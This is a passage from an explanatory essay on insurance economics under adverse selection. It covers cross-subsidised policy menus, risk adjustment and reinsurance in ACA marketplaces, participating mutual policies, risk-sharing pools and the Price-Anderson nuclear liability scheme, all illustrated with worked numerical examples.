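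Several models avoid this outcome by changing how insurers respond to each other. In Netzer and Scheuer's model, which Dionne and colleagues describe, insurers can leave the market at a small cost after seeing their rivals' offers, and the subsidised menu is the only equilibrium. In Asheim and Nilssen's, insurers can renegotiate with their customers but must offer them all the same new terms. Dionne and colleagues also cite the economist Martin Hellwig's warning that such results are very sensitive to small details of the rules.

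Crocker and Snow also showed that a regulator can tax one contract and subsidise the other, and so achieve the same result as if it could tax people by type. This does not rely on insurers' expectations about their rivals. In the example, the regulator would charge 1.34 on the policy meant for safe buyers and pay 12.1 on the policy meant for risky ones. Each policy then breaks even after tax, so an insurer no longer needs profits from safe buyers to cover losses on risky ones. The rival with the 8.2 policy would also pay the 1.34, and would lose 0.1 on each customer.

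The tax has to apply to every policy that a rival might use to attract safe buyers, not just to the one in the official menu. The subsidy has to be narrower, and paid only on full cover sold for 32.9. If the regulator paid 12.1 on any policy with full cover, an insurer could sell full cover to everyone for 10. It would collect 22.1 per customer, including the subsidy, and pay out 18 on average. The regulator would then be subsidising all ten buyers and have no one left to tax. To set the price of 32.9, the regulator has to know both loss probabilities, the share of risky buyers and how much buyers dislike risk, but not which buyers are risky.

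The value of intervening also depends on whether insurers already use some contracts to subsidize others. Gemmo and colleagues simulated an insurance market under two assumptions about competition. In the first, insurers offered the Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence menu, which allows such subsidies. In the second, based on a model by Azevedo and Gottlieb, the price of each contract equalled its average cost, which rules them out. Consumers were about 20% better off in the first market. A law requiring nearly full cover raised their welfare by more than 25% in the market without subsidies, but only about a tenth as much in the market with them. So most of the mandate's apparent benefit came from making up for the lack of subsidies, and very little came from overcoming hidden information itself.

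### What if firms can buy several policies?

The planner in these models sees everything a buyer purchases, but a regulator may see only the policies inside its own scheme. In that case the subsidised menu no longer works. In the example, a risky buyer could take the safe buyers' policy, with 36.7 of cover for 8.7, and buy the remaining 38.3 of cover elsewhere at its own fair price of 23.0. The total of 31.7 is 1.2 less than the official price of full cover. Once risky buyers do this, the safe buyers' policy costs the scheme 8.8 per customer and brings in 8.7, so the scheme runs a deficit.

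Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2020), in *The Social Costs of Side Trading*, work out what the planner can still achieve. In their model, buyers may refuse the planner's contracts or add private ones to them, and the planner can neither see nor prevent this. Suppose safe buyers end up with an amount of cover *q*₁ for a premium *t*₁, and risky buyers with *q*₂ for *t*₂. Let *c* be the average expected cost of one unit of cover across all buyers and *c*₂ the cost for risky buyers. The outcome can last only if

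*t*₁ = *cq*₁ and *t*₂ − *t*₁ = *c*₂(*q*₂ − *q*₁).

Everyone buys a basic layer at the average cost, and risky buyers add a second layer at their own cost. If the planner charged more than average cost for the basic layer, a private insurer could undercut it and make a profit even if every buyer switched to it. If the planner charged more than *c*₂ for the second layer, a private insurer could undercut that too. Since the planner must balance its budget, it cannot charge less for either layer without charging more for the other.

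Attar and colleagues also prove that only one size of basic layer survives, the one that safe buyers like best at these prices. In the example, a unit of cover costs 0.24 on average. Safe buyers want 41.4 units at that price, and risky buyers buy the same amount plus another 33.6 units at 0.6 each. Safe buyers end up with the equivalent of 82.7, only 0.1 less than under the subsidised menu, and risky buyers end up with 69.9, which is 2.8 more. The ten buyers together are slightly better off than under that menu, but the regulator can no longer control how much each type gets.

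The result is much worse for safe buyers when more buyers are risky. Once a third of buyers are risky, the average price is so high that safe buyers want no cover. When half are risky, a planner who could see every policy could give safe buyers 10.3 of cover at their own fair price, but one who cannot would have to leave them uninsured.

A mandate weakens this conclusion, because half of the argument assumes that buyers can refuse the basic layer. If the law makes everyone buy 60 units at the average price of 0.24, a private insurer cannot undo the transfer by selling more cover. Each risky buyer receives a subsidy of 21.6, and each safe buyer pays 2.4 of it. The regulator can set the size of the transfer by setting the size of the compulsory layer, but it still cannot charge risky buyers more for extra cover than a private insurer would.

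*Regulating Insurance Markets*, by Attar and colleagues, finds that competing insurers, left alone, could not reach the same two-layer outcome as a planner. An insurer would sell basic cover only to safe buyers, and use slightly underpriced top-ups to steer risky buyers towards its rivals' basic policies. It would lose a little on the top-ups and make much more on the safe buyers. The paper's proposed ban on loss-making contracts would stop this. According to an earlier draft by Attar and colleagues, the regulator would need to know only each insurer's total profit on each contract, and nothing about individual customers. The conditions are demanding, because the proof covers only certain kinds of risk preference and insurers must keep offering some policies that nobody buys. Those policies make it unprofitable to lure away the safe customers.

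### Which levels of cover can prices support?

A regulator might first decide how much cover each type of firm should have and then look for premiums that make every type choose the policy meant for it, but such premiums do not always exist.

In the earlier example, the fair premium for full cover is $100 million for a safe firm and $300 million for a risky one. Moving from half to full cover is worth $62.5 million to the safe firm and $187.5 million to the risky one, counting both the expected loss and the burden of risk. If the regulator wants safe firms to have half cover and risky firms to have full cover, it can set the price difference between the two policies anywhere between those figures, and each firm will choose the intended policy. If it instead wanted safe firms to have full cover and risky firms to have half, the extra cover would have to cost at most $62.5 million for safe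 firms to buy it and at least $187.5 million for risky firms to refuse it, and no price meets both conditions.

Andraos and Ghossoub (2026), in *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection*, give the exact condition for any number of types. Let *w*(*i*, *j*) be the value to type *i* of the cover meant for type *j*, before subtracting the premium. Take any group of types and pass each one's cover to the next, with the last type's cover going to the first. Suitable premiums exist if and only if no such exchange, among any group, raises the total value of the cover to the types in it. For two types, this means

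*w*(1, 2) + *w*(2, 1) ≤ *w*(1, 1) + *w*(2, 2).

The condition is necessary because, if every type prefers its own policy, adding up those preferences around the circle cancels the premiums and leaves only the values of the cover. The condition is also sufficient, though this is harder to show. Jean-Charles Rochet proved a general theorem of this kind in 1987 for preferences in which money adds to or subtracts from the value of everything else. Andraos and Ghossoub apply it to a single insurer, which is a fair description of one compulsory pool. In their model, customers overweight bad outcomes, and riskier customers also dislike risk more.

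For common kinds of policy, the condition is that riskier types must get at least as much cover as safer ones. If policies differ only in their deductible, the part of a loss that the buyer pays first, riskier types' deductibles must be no higher. If policies differ in the share of losses covered or in the maximum payout, riskier types must have at least as large a share or maximum. So in this model, a regulator cannot reward safe firms with more generous cover.

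Andraos and Ghossoub also show that if risk varies continuously across buyers, the levels of cover determine the premiums that lead each buyer to choose the policy meant for it, up to a constant that is the same for everyone. A balanced budget then determines the constant, so the choice of cover also determines who subsidises whom. In one of their numerical examples, losses run up to 100 and the insurer covers 20% of them for the safest type and 70% for the riskiest. The riskiest type must pay 33.9 more than the safest, but its expected payout is 36.7 higher, so it gains 2.8 relative to the safest. The regulator could change this difference only by changing the cover.

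With only two types of firm, the regulator has some choice over how much safe firms subsidize risky ones, but it cannot eliminate the subsidy. In the industry with equal numbers of each type, half cover for a safe firm and full cover for a risky one together cost $350 million. Fair premiums would be $50 million and $300 million, but risky firms would switch to the safe firms' policy because it is $250 million cheaper. The largest difference they will accept is $187.5 million, which means charging safe firms $81.25 million and risky firms $268.75 million. At the smallest workable difference, safe firms pay $143.75 million. The regulator can therefore set the transfer from a safe firm to a risky one anywhere between $31.25 million and $93.75 million a year.

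### Transfers between observable classes

Regulators usually know more about firms than the planner in these models does. They can inspect firms, sort them into classes and charge each class a different price. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) analyses tariffs built this way. The insurer assigns buyers to classes, calculates a common price for each class, and then adds surcharges to some classes and gives rebates to others so that the adjustments average zero. The paper is mainly about fairness between legally protected groups, but the same mathematics shows how far classes can replace knowledge of each firm's risk.

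Suppose an inspection divides the industry into two classes of equal size. Four-fifths of the firms in the first class are safe, and four-fifths of those in the second are risky. The average fair premium is $140 million in the first class and $260 million in the second. Charging these amounts is better than charging everyone $200 million, but it still overcharges safe firms in the first class by $40 million and safe firms in the second by $160 million.

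Hansen and colleagues measure the mismatch by the average squared difference between what buyers pay and what their risk would justify. However the insurer sets class prices, the mismatch cannot fall below the average variance of risk within the classes. In the example, the minimum is 6,400 with two classes and 10,000 with a single price, in squared millions of dollars. Their formula for merging two classes gives the same difference. If the classes contain shares *a* and *b* of all firms, and their average prices differ by *D*, merging them adds *abD*²/(*a* + *b*) to the mismatch, which here is a quarter of 120², or 3,600.

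Balanced transfers between the classes cannot reduce the mismatch any further. Suppose the regulator gives the first class a $40 million rebate and the second a $40 million surcharge, which makes their prices $100 million and $300 million. Most firms now pay exactly what their risk justifies, but one in five is in the wrong class and pays $200 million too much or too little, so the mismatch rises to 8,000.

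Prices can match risk exactly only if every firm in a class has the same fair premium. Even then, transfers that sum to zero can produce fair prices only if the average starting price equals the average fair premium. For example, if the scheme first charged the safe class $120 million and the risky class $320 million, and both prices were above the fair premiums, such transfers could not lower both to the fair level.

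Hansen and colleagues assign buyers to classes according to their true type, which no regulator could do in practice. They present this as a theoretical benchmark and leave classes based on noisy observations to later work. The variance calculation above also applies to an imperfect inspection, and better inspections would reduce the remaining differences within each class. Any transfer between safe and risky firms in the same class still has to go through a pooled layer of cover or a menu of policies.

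## How do transfers between insurers stop competition from breaking the pool?

A law can make every firm buy full cover and still leave several insurers competing to sell it. Suppose the law also makes each insurer charge all its customers the same price. In the industry with equal numbers of safe and risky firms, that price is $200 million if every insurer has an average mix of customers. An insurer then expects to make $100 million on each safe firm and lose $100 million on each risky one, so it will try to attract the safe firms.

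A minimum-cover rule stops an insurer from attracting safe firms with a smaller policy, but the insurer could still attract them with other terms. For example, it could insist on frequent inspections, which a risky firm would probably mind more than a safe one. *Market Design in Regulated Health Insurance Markets* (Einav, Finkelstein and Tebaldi, 2024) mentions gym memberships, a restricted choice of doctors and targeted advertising among the ways health insurers attract healthy customers.

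Suppose these methods leave insurers A and B with the same number of customers, but 70% of A's are safe and only 30% of B's are. A expects claims of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 300 = $160 million a firm, and B expects $240 million. If each insurer charges its own average cost, the same cover costs $80 million more from B, so B's safe firms will want to switch. If all of them do, while B's risky firms stay to avoid A's inspections, A's average cost falls to about $146 million and B's rises to $300 million. The pool has then split even though every firm still has the cover that the law requires.

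If a single insurer tried to prevent this by using profits from safe customers to hold down the price for risky ones, a rival could offer the safe customers a lower price, as with the subsidised menu. Transfers can survive competition only if every insurer, including new ones, has to take part.

### A payment of $40 million a firm

Risk equalisation is a system of transfers that compensates insurers whose customers are riskier than average. In the example, expected claims across both insurers average $200 million per firm. A pays $40 million for each of its firms, which raises its cost per firm from $160 million to $200 million. B receives $40 million for each of its firms, which lowers its cost per firm from $240 million to $200 million. A's payments fund the transfers to B, so the scheme needs no outside money.

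The marketplaces for individual health insurance that the Affordable Care Act (ACA) created in the United States have transfers of this kind, which Americans call risk adjustment. The regulator gives each customer a risk score, which estimates that person's cost relative to the average. Geruso, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Two-Margin Problem in Insurance Markets*, give a simplified version of the formula, in which the transfer per customer to plan *j* is

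*T*ⱼ = (*R*ⱼ/*R* − 1) × *P*,

where *R*ⱼ is the average score of the plan's customers, *R* is the average score in the whole market and *P* is the average premium. A safe firm would have a score of 0.5 and a risky firm 1.5, so A's average is 0.8 and B's is 1.2. With an average premium of $200 million, the formula gives the same $40 million payment.

The transfers sum to zero even if the insurers differ in size, because *R* is an average over all customers. If A had three times as many firms as B, expected claims would average $180 million per firm. A would then pay $20 million per firm, and B would receive $60 million per firm.

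When scores are exact, an insurer no longer gains by attracting safe firms. It spends a safe firm's $200 million premium on $100 million of expected claims and a $100 million payment into the scheme. A risky firm costs it $300 million in expected claims, but it receives $100 million from the scheme. Insurers can still profit by cutting costs. If insurer A finds a way to reduce its expected claims by $10 million a firm without changing its customers' scores, it pays the same transfer and keeps the saving.

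### What the regulator has to know

A regulator that cannot see which firms are risky has to base the scores on something else, such as the inspection described earlier, which puts four-fifths of firms in the right class. Firms in the safer class get a score of 0.7 and those in the riskier class get 1.3. If the inspectors make mistakes equally often with both insurers' customers, they put 62% of A's firms in the safer class. A's average score is then 0.928, and it pays only $14.4 million a firm. An insurer charging $200 million would still make $64 million on the average safe firm.

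Health insurers have much richer data, but their risk scores are incomplete too. Geruso and colleagues applied the ACA's scoring model to claims records from Massachusetts and found that the scores accounted for only about a third of the correlation between what people would pay for insurance and what they cost to insure.

The regulator could try to make up the shortfall by multiplying every transfer. In the inspection example, multiplying by about 2.8 would raise A's payment to $40 million. But insurers would then receive about $167 million from the scheme for each firm in the riskier class. Adding the $200 million premium and subtracting $260 million in average expected claims leaves a profit of about $107 million per firm, so insurers would start seeking out the firms that inspectors had marked as risky.

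Risk adjustment is one of several tools, and each requires different information.

| Tool | Payment | What the regulator has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk adjustment | To the insurer, fixed in advance by the customer's score | Expected claims for each score |
| Reinsurance | To the insurer, a share of actual claims above a threshold | Actual claims |
| Uniform subsidy | To the buyer, the same for everyone | Who has bought a policy |
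| Targeted subsidy | To the buyer, larger for safer groups | Each group's expected claims and willingness to pay |

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers, and a government can provide it. Kim and Li (2025), in *Reinsurance, Financial Frictions, and Subsidy Efficiency*, describe Colorado's programme, which pays insurers a share *k* of each customer's yearly claims between $30,000 and $400,000. For a customer with claims of *c* dollars above the threshold, the insurer receives

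*k* × (min(*c*, 400,000) − 30,000).

The share varies by region from 40% to 80%. At 60%, a customer with claims of $130,000 brings the insurer $60,000.

The same idea can equalise risk without scores. Suppose a fund pays half of every $10 billion loss and charges insurers an equal levy for each firm they cover. It expects to pay out $50 million a year for a safe firm and $150 million for a risky one, so the levy is $100 million. Each insurer's cost is its half of the losses plus the levy, which comes to 80 + 100 = $180 million a firm for A and 120 + 100 = $220 million for B. The fund has moved $20 million a firm from A to B, although nobody knows which firms are safe. Paying the whole loss would move the full $40 million, but insurers would then bear none of the losses they could help prevent. Einav and colleagues note that new markets often base transfers on actual costs, while mature ones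 have enough data to predict them. They add that payments based on actual costs give insurers more room to game the system.

Colorado's reinsurance programme relies on outside funding rather than balanced transfers between insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Colorado 1332 State Innovation Waiver Application for Reinsurance Program* (2019) estimated that it would cost about $250 million in 2020, to be funded by a fee on hospitals, state funds and federal money. CMS (2021), the federal agency that oversees the marketplaces, reported a federal contribution of about $133 million for 2021.

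### Why fixing one margin can worsen the other

Buyers decide whether to insure (the extensive margin) and how much cover to buy (the intensive margin). A transfer that improves one can make the other worse.

In the earlier example, safe firms buy half cover and risky firms buy full cover. Starting from fair premiums, the regulator charges *T* million dollars on each half-cover policy and pays *T* million on each full-cover policy. As before, *T* must be at least 31.25, or risky firms will choose half cover too. But half cover now costs 50 + *T* million dollars, and a safe firm that is free to go uninsured will pay at most $87.5 million for it, so *T* can be at most 37.5.

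A transfer of $40 million would therefore get risky firms to buy full cover but drive safe firms out of insurance altogether. If the law requires at least half cover, safe firms cannot leave, and *T* can again be as high as 93.75.

A mandate without transfers has the opposite side effect. It brings in safe firms, which choose the smallest policy allowed and lower its price. The low price then attracts risky firms that used to buy more cover. In the earlier example with a $5 billion minimum, risky firms gave up half of their cover.

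Geruso and colleagues simulated both side effects in a health insurance market. Much of their data on demand and costs came from *Subsidizing Health Insurance for Low-Income Adults* (Finkelstein, Hendren and Shepard, 2019), which studied Massachusetts residents around the income levels where state subsidies dropped. Each $40 rise in the monthly premium reduced enrolment by about 25%, and the people who would buy only at the lower premium tended to cost less to insure.

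In the simulations, people choose a generous plan, a basic plan or no insurance. One version assumes that the basic plan costs the insurer as much as the generous plan for any given person, and is cheaper only because it attracts healthier people. With a fixed subsidy and no penalty for being uninsured, 42% of people chose the generous plan and 35% went without insurance. A penalty of just over $40 a month got everyone insured, but the generous plan's share fell to 23%. These simulations included transfers at the ACA's level, which were too weak to prevent the shift to the basic plan.

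Stronger transfers had the reverse effect when the basic plan cost insurers 15% less to provide and subsidies were again fixed. Doubling the ACA's transfers moved everyone who was still insured into the generous plan, but left the uninsured share 15 percentage points higher than with no transfers. Compared with the ACA's level, the doubling lowered welfare by an average of $68 per consumer, though this figure depends heavily on the assumed social cost of being uninsured.

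The conflict does not always arise. When the basic plan had no cost advantage, stronger transfers slightly reduced the number of uninsured people, because the basic plan's costliest customers moved to the generous plan and the basic plan's price fell. Subsidies tied to the price of the cheapest plan also largely protected enrolment.

How strong the transfers should be depends on how strong the mandate is. Geruso and colleagues show this in a version of their model where the basic plan costs 10% less, which they chose because the mandate and transfers interact strongly there. Welfare was lowest when one policy was strong and the other weak. This favours strong transfers in a compulsory pool with competing insurers, because firms cannot respond by dropping out.

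*Two-margin* conflicts arise when buyers choose one of several complete policies, because a subsidy for basic cover then draws customers away from generous cover. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) compares this with a market where people buy a basic policy first and can then add a separate top-up, as Americans do with Medicare and private supplements. In that market, a small subsidy for the basic policy brings in more buyers without changing who buys the top-up, provided that some buyers stop at the basic policy and that its price does not affect what people will pay for the top-up. Large companies often buy liability insurance in layers, so a compulsory bottom layer might avoid much of the conflict.

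### Subsidies against risk adjustment

Einav and colleagues ask whether a government with a fixed budget should pay insurers through risk adjustment or pay buyers through subsidies. If competition keeps insurers' profits at zero, a uniform subsidy can achieve any result that risk adjustment can, at the same cost. Paying insurers an average of $50 million per firm would cut a $200 million premium to $150 million, which is the same net price that buyers would pay with the earlier $50 million subsidy.

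Subsidies do better when insurers have market power. An insurer's most profitable price is

*p* = *AC* + (*q*/|*q*′|) × (1 − *AC*′),

where *AC* is its average cost per customer, *q* is its number of customers, and *q*′ and *AC*′ are the changes in each when the price rises by a dollar. Under adverse selection *AC*′ is positive, because a higher price drives away the cheapest customers. The fear of losing them restrains the insurer. Risk adjustment makes these customers less valuable to keep, so the insurer adds a larger markup.

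The effect can be large. Using estimates from California's marketplace for 2014 to 2017, the researchers simulated a single insurer selling one plan in West Los Angeles. With risk adjustment, the government had to spend $124 a year per potential buyer to enrol about 20,000 people, and the insurer's markup was $1,437. A uniform subsidy enrolled the same number for $72 per potential buyer, with a markup of $82. Spending the full $124 on the subsidy enrolled about 30,000 people.

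They then simulated several insurers that each sold a bronze plan, covering 60% of medical costs, and a silver plan, covering 70%. The government spent $1,000 per potential buyer in each case. Consumer surplus in the table is the value of insurance to buyers minus what they pay for it.

| | Risk adjustment | Uniform subsidy | Subsidy targeted by risk | Subsidy larger for silver plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
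| Share enrolled | 28.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% | 31.1% |
| Average share of costs covered | 67.0% | 61.1% | 60.8% | 63.6% |
| Markup per customer | $876 | $568 | $580 | $330 |
| Consumer surplus per potential buyer | $300 | $284 | $275 | $309 |

The first two subsidies enrolled more people than risk adjustment did, but buyers chose less cover and consumers as a whole were worse off. A larger subsidy for silver plans solved this problem. The targeted subsidy enrolled the most people in the table by giving more to low-risk people, but the highest-risk buyers paid $1,414 a year, compared with $301 under the uniform subsidy. Einav and colleagues acknowledge that giving healthier people more money may be politically difficult.

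Much of the case for subsidies does not apply to a compulsory pool with a balanced budget, because everyone is already enrolled and there is no outside money to spend. The comparison also treats policy terms as fixed, so it leaves out how insurers can change them to attract safe customers, which is the main problem risk equalisation has to solve in a compulsory pool. The finding about markups is still a warning, because firms that must insure cannot respond to high prices by leaving, and equalisation makes insurers less afraid of losing their safest customers. Unless insurers compete hard on price, the regulator may have to limit premiums.

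### When insurers need protection too

An insurer that suffers unexpectedly large claims may fall below its legal minimum of capital and have to raise more at high cost. Kim and Li argue that insurers therefore add a charge to their premiums for bearing this risk. Risk adjustment changes a customer's expected cost but not how much that cost might vary, while reinsurance reduces both.

Eighteen American states had started reinsurance programmes for their individual health insurance markets by 2023. Kim and Li compared how premiums changed after the programmes began with how they changed in states without them, and found that premiums fell by about 13.7%. In Colorado, each dollar the government spent on reinsurance reduced spending on premiums by about $1.34. Insurers with market power would normally pass on less than a dollar, so the result suggests that the programme also lowered their cost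 of bearing risk. Insurers also bought less private reinsurance, which had cost them on average 1.66 times the claims it was expected to cover.

In Kim and Li's simulation of the Colorado market, 74% of the price reduction came from lower claims, 11% from lower risk and 15% from stronger competition by small insurers. They also found that moving 8% of the money for premium subsidies into reinsurance would make consumers better off. However, their main model leaves out the risk-adjustment transfers that operate in the same market. *Insurer Risk and Public Risk-Sharing* (Kim and Li, 2026), a later version of the study, still finds that reinsurance has an advantage over premium subsidies.

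In theory, either reinsurance or a premium subsidy can be cheaper. Reinsurance pays out most for risky customers, who would usually have bought insurance anyway, while a premium subsidy does not favour them. Suppose there is a single insurer, and a fund pays half of each $10 billion loss. The fund spends an average of $100 million a firm, but only $50 million on a safe one. If only safe firms are undecided about buying, reinsurance is the cheaper way to lower the premium when it cuts the insurer's risk charge on a safe firm by more than $50 million. A cut that large is plausible for a $10 billion loss, but it cannot be confirmed from the Colorado data, which concern claims of thousands of dollars.

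### What rare catastrophes lack

Health insurers have many customers, so their total claims are fairly predictable. California's marketplace, for example, enrolled over a million people a year. In Kim and Li's simulations, an insurer with 10,000 customers still had a 17% chance that claims would exceed expectations by 5%, and controlling this kind of risk took at least 100,000 customers. An insurer covering equal numbers of the safe and risky firms in the example would need about 18,000 firms to reduce that chance to 17%. If it covered only ten firms and their losses were independent, it would have no claims in about 82% of years. In the other years, it would owe at least $10 billion, five times the yearly average.

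Health regulators can also use frequent claims to build and check risk scores. The ACA's scores use the diagnoses in people's claims, and a regulator can compare the scores with those people's later medical costs. Even so, the best current scoring models explain only a small part of the variation in medical spending, and Einav and colleagues represent them with scores that explain 10% or 30% of it. There are almost no catastrophe claims from which to build a score, and a single firm's record could take decades to show whether it was safe, so the regulator would have to rely on inspections and expert judgement. Insurers would also have a reason to make their own customers look dangerous, because higher scores would bring them larger transfers.

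A fund that shares insurers' actual losses can work without risk scores, provided it has enough cash to pay large claims. Suppose the fund pays half of every loss and charges a yearly levy of $100 million for each of ten firms. It would collect $1 billion a year but owe $5 billion after a single $10 billion catastrophe. Its budget would balance on average, but if the catastrophe came in the first year, the fund would have to borrow or collect more from the insurers afterwards. With so few firms, the law could instead require them all to use one insurer. Risk equalisation would then be unnecessary, because no rival could lure away the safe firms.

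## Can the insured firms pool their own risk and settle up after a loss?

If the law makes a handful of firms buy from one insurer, the firms could own that insurer themselves. An insurer owned by its policyholders is called a mutual. Members pay a premium, or advance call, at the start of the year. If claims then exceed the mutual's assets, it can charge members a supplementary call. If claims are low, it can return part of the premium as a dividend or keep the money for a bad year. *Participating insurance contracts and the Rothschild-Stiglitz equilibrium puzzle* (Picard, 2009) reports that mutuals had 24% of the insurance market at the end of 2006, and about 40% in Germany and France.

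Settling up after a loss removes the need to build up a fund first. But if ten firms agreed to split every loss equally, each would have to find $1 billion at short notice after a $10 billion catastrophe. Safer firms would still subsidize riskier ones, by the same amount on average as with premiums paid in advance.

Extra calls do change what happens when a rival insurer tries to lure the safe firms away.

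### How extra calls deter a rival

A participating policy shares the insurer's profits and losses with the policyholder. Rothschild and Stiglitz consider only policies with a fixed premium. Picard keeps the rest of their model but also lets insurers sell participating policies.

In the earlier industry, one firm in ten is risky, and the pooled policy that safe firms like best is $8 billion of cover for $96 million. A rival then offers $7 billion of cover for $80 million.

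| Yearly cost, $ million | Pool before the offer | Rival's policy | Pool after safe firms leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe firm | 118 | 114.5 | |
| Risky firm, fixed premium | 162 | 183.5 | 162 |
| Risky firm, participating policy | 162 | 183.5 | 306 |

If the pool charges a fixed premium, safe firms accept the rival's offer and save $3.5 million each. The rival collects $80 million per firm and expects to pay out $70 million. The original insurer is left with only the risky firms and loses $144 million on each.

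With a participating policy, the risky firms have to cover that $144 million themselves. Staying would now cost each of them $306 million, so they follow the safe firms to the rival. The rival then insures the whole industry and expects to pay out $84 million per firm, which is $4 million more than it collects.

The rival cannot make its plan work by changing the terms. A premium of $84 million would let it break even, but a safe firm would then bear $118.5 million and prefer the pool. To keep the risky firms out, the rival would have to cut its cover to about $3.2 billion. Even at a fair price, that policy would cost a safe firm $123 million a year, including uncovered losses. No offer both attracts the safe firms and makes money, so the pool is an equilibrium.

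The insurer has to pass on most of the shortfall, but not all of it. In this example, the risky firms must face a call of at least $112 million out of the $144 million. If the call were smaller, a rival could offer about $4 billion of cover at slightly more than the fair price and attract only safe firms.

Safe firms join this pool without a mandate, because joining costs them less than buying separate contracts or going uninsured. Each safe firm pays $16 million more than its fair premium, and the extra from nine safe firms funds the $144 million discount for one risky firm.

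Wilson's model produces the same pool, but Picard objects that its insurers can withdraw loss-making policies, so they are not committed to selling what they have announced. In Picard's version, insurers don't withdraw policies, because the policy sets out in advance who pays if the safe members leave.

### Where the argument stops working

The voluntary pool lasts only while no more than about one firm in eight is risky. Above that share, safe firms prefer a small policy at their own fair price, and a rival can sell it to them. In the industry with equal numbers of each type, a mutual would therefore need a mandate to keep both types in one pool.

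If insurers can sell several policies at once, participating policies support the subsidised menu. In the earlier example, a rival could attract the safe buyers by offering 35 units of cover for 8.2. If the original insurer's policies are participating, the risky buyers' premium rises from 32.9 to 45 when the safe buyers leave. The risky buyers then take the rival's policy as well, and the rival loses money because it pays out an average of 8.4 per customer. The menu therefore remains viable without the tax that Crocker and Snow proposed.

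With three or more types of firm, it also matters which members pay the extra call. Suppose the safest and the middling firms both subsidise the riskiest, and every member shares any shortfall equally. If only a few firms are middling, a rival can attract them without raising the other members' costs much, so the riskiest firms stay and the rival profits. Picard's general proof avoids this by exempting the safest type in each subsidised group from extra calls.

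The argument has to assume that members can see how their insurer is doing and that each holds only one policy. A bigger difficulty is that many mutuals recover a loss by raising the next year's premium, and members may be able to leave before then. A risky firm that left a year after the safe ones would reveal that it was risky, which might discourage it from leaving so late. Picard leaves open whether that would be enough to stop a rival. A mutual could reduce the problem by making former members liable for calls from their years of membership.

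In Picard's model, each insurer has so many customers that its profits are predictable, and no member ever pays an extra premium in equilibrium. But a mutual of ten firms facing $10 billion losses would have to charge its members large extra premiums purely because of bad luck.

Picard predicts that mutuals will dominate where safe customers subsidise risky ones, and that ordinary insurers will sell at fair prices elsewhere. The popularity of mutuals fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it, because there are other explanations. One, which Picard notes, is economists' argument that mutuals are better at covering risks that insurers cannot diversify.

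### Dividing the gains when everyone's risk is known

Firms can also benefit from pooling when everyone knows how risky each firm is, because each then carries a small part of many risks instead of all of its own. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (Blier-Wong and Lauzier, 2026) studies how members can divide that benefit so that nobody objects.

They measure each member's cost of bearing a risk in money, so that a certain extra dollar of loss always raises the cost by exactly one dollar. Let *ρ*ᵢ be member *i*'s cost measure and *ζ*ᵢ its own uncertain loss. For any group *A*, let *C*(*A*) be the lowest total cost the group can reach by sharing out its members' losses. The gain from pooling is then

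*ν*(*A*) = Σ *ρ*ᵢ(*ζ*ᵢ) − *C*(*A*),

where the sum runs over the members of *A*.

Suppose one safe and one risky firm form a pool, and their losses are independent. Alone and uninsured, the safe firm bears $150 million a year and the risky firm $450 million, including their burdens of risk. If each firm's burden is proportional to the variance of what it has to pay, they do best by splitting every loss equally. Each then bears an expected loss of $200 million and a burden of $50 million, so their combined total falls from $600 million to $500 million.

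The equal split raises the safe firm's cost from $150 million to $250 million. The risky firm can compensate it with a fixed yearly payment. Any payment between $100 million and $200 million leaves both firms at least as well off as they were alone. Blier-Wong and Lauzier prove more generally that once a pool shares its risks in the cheapest way, fixed payments that sum to zero can divide the gain in any proportions, including all those that leave no member worse off.

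Even if every member consents to the pool, it may break up if some could do better by leaving together. The paper proves that when every member dislikes risk, the gain can always be divided so that no subgroup could do better by forming its own pool. Economists call the set of such divisions the core.

A harder condition to meet is that existing members should never be worse off when a new one joins. Splitting the pool's total cost in proportion to each member's expected loss often meets this condition. It does so if and only if the pool's cost per dollar of expected loss never rises as the pool grows. In the example, that ratio is 1 + 1/(2*n*) for a pool of *n* firms, so it falls with each new member.

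| Yearly cost, $ million | Alone | One safe and one risky firm | Five of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe firm | 150 | 125 | 105 |
| Risky firm | 450 | 375 | 315 |

Safe firms have no reason to keep risky ones out of this pool. If the five safe firms left to form their own pool, each would bear $110 million instead of $105 million.

Under other reasonable rules, a new member can raise an existing member's cost. A second rule in the paper imitates a market by charging each firm for the risk it adds and paying it for the risk it carries. With one safe and one risky firm, the safe firm's cost under this rule is $100 million. When another safe firm joins, that rises to about $106 million, because the newcomer competes to carry the risky firm's losses. If all members tend to suffer losses at the same time, pooling diversifies very little, and a larger pool helps mainly by bringing in members,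 such as reinsurers, that can bear risk more cheaply.

All these results assume that the pool knows how risky each member is. To reach the figures in the table, the ten firms split every loss equally, and each risky firm also pays $105 million a year while each safe firm receives $105 million. A risky firm that passed as safe would be about $210 million a year better off. If every firm claimed to be safe, no firm would make the payments, and each would bear $210 million, which is more than the $150 million a safe firm would bear alone. Safe firms would also find it harder to break away together if riskiness were hidden, because they could not recognise each other.

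### What every American reactor owes after an accident

Since 1975, the United States has had a compulsory scheme that charges its members after a loss. It operates under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires owners of nuclear power plants to carry liability insurance and limits what they can owe. The figures below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

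| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay per accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |
| Industry calls | All 95 participating reactors, up to about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same reactors, up to $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

Suppose an accident does $10.5 billion of damage to the public. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors pay the other $10 billion in equal shares of about $105 million per reactor, including the one that had the accident. The owner of that reactor takes on all liability for the damage, and after a severe release it gives up most of its legal defences.

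Nobody has set the industry's $15 billion aside. The standard policy in federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 140.109 Appendix I*) pays out only the calls that insurers actually receive, plus a contingent amount of their own. The law caps each reactor's calls at $24.7 million a year, so a full call would take more than six years to collect, and the whole industry would contribute at most about $2.3 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service observes that the cap protects owners but could delay payments to victims.

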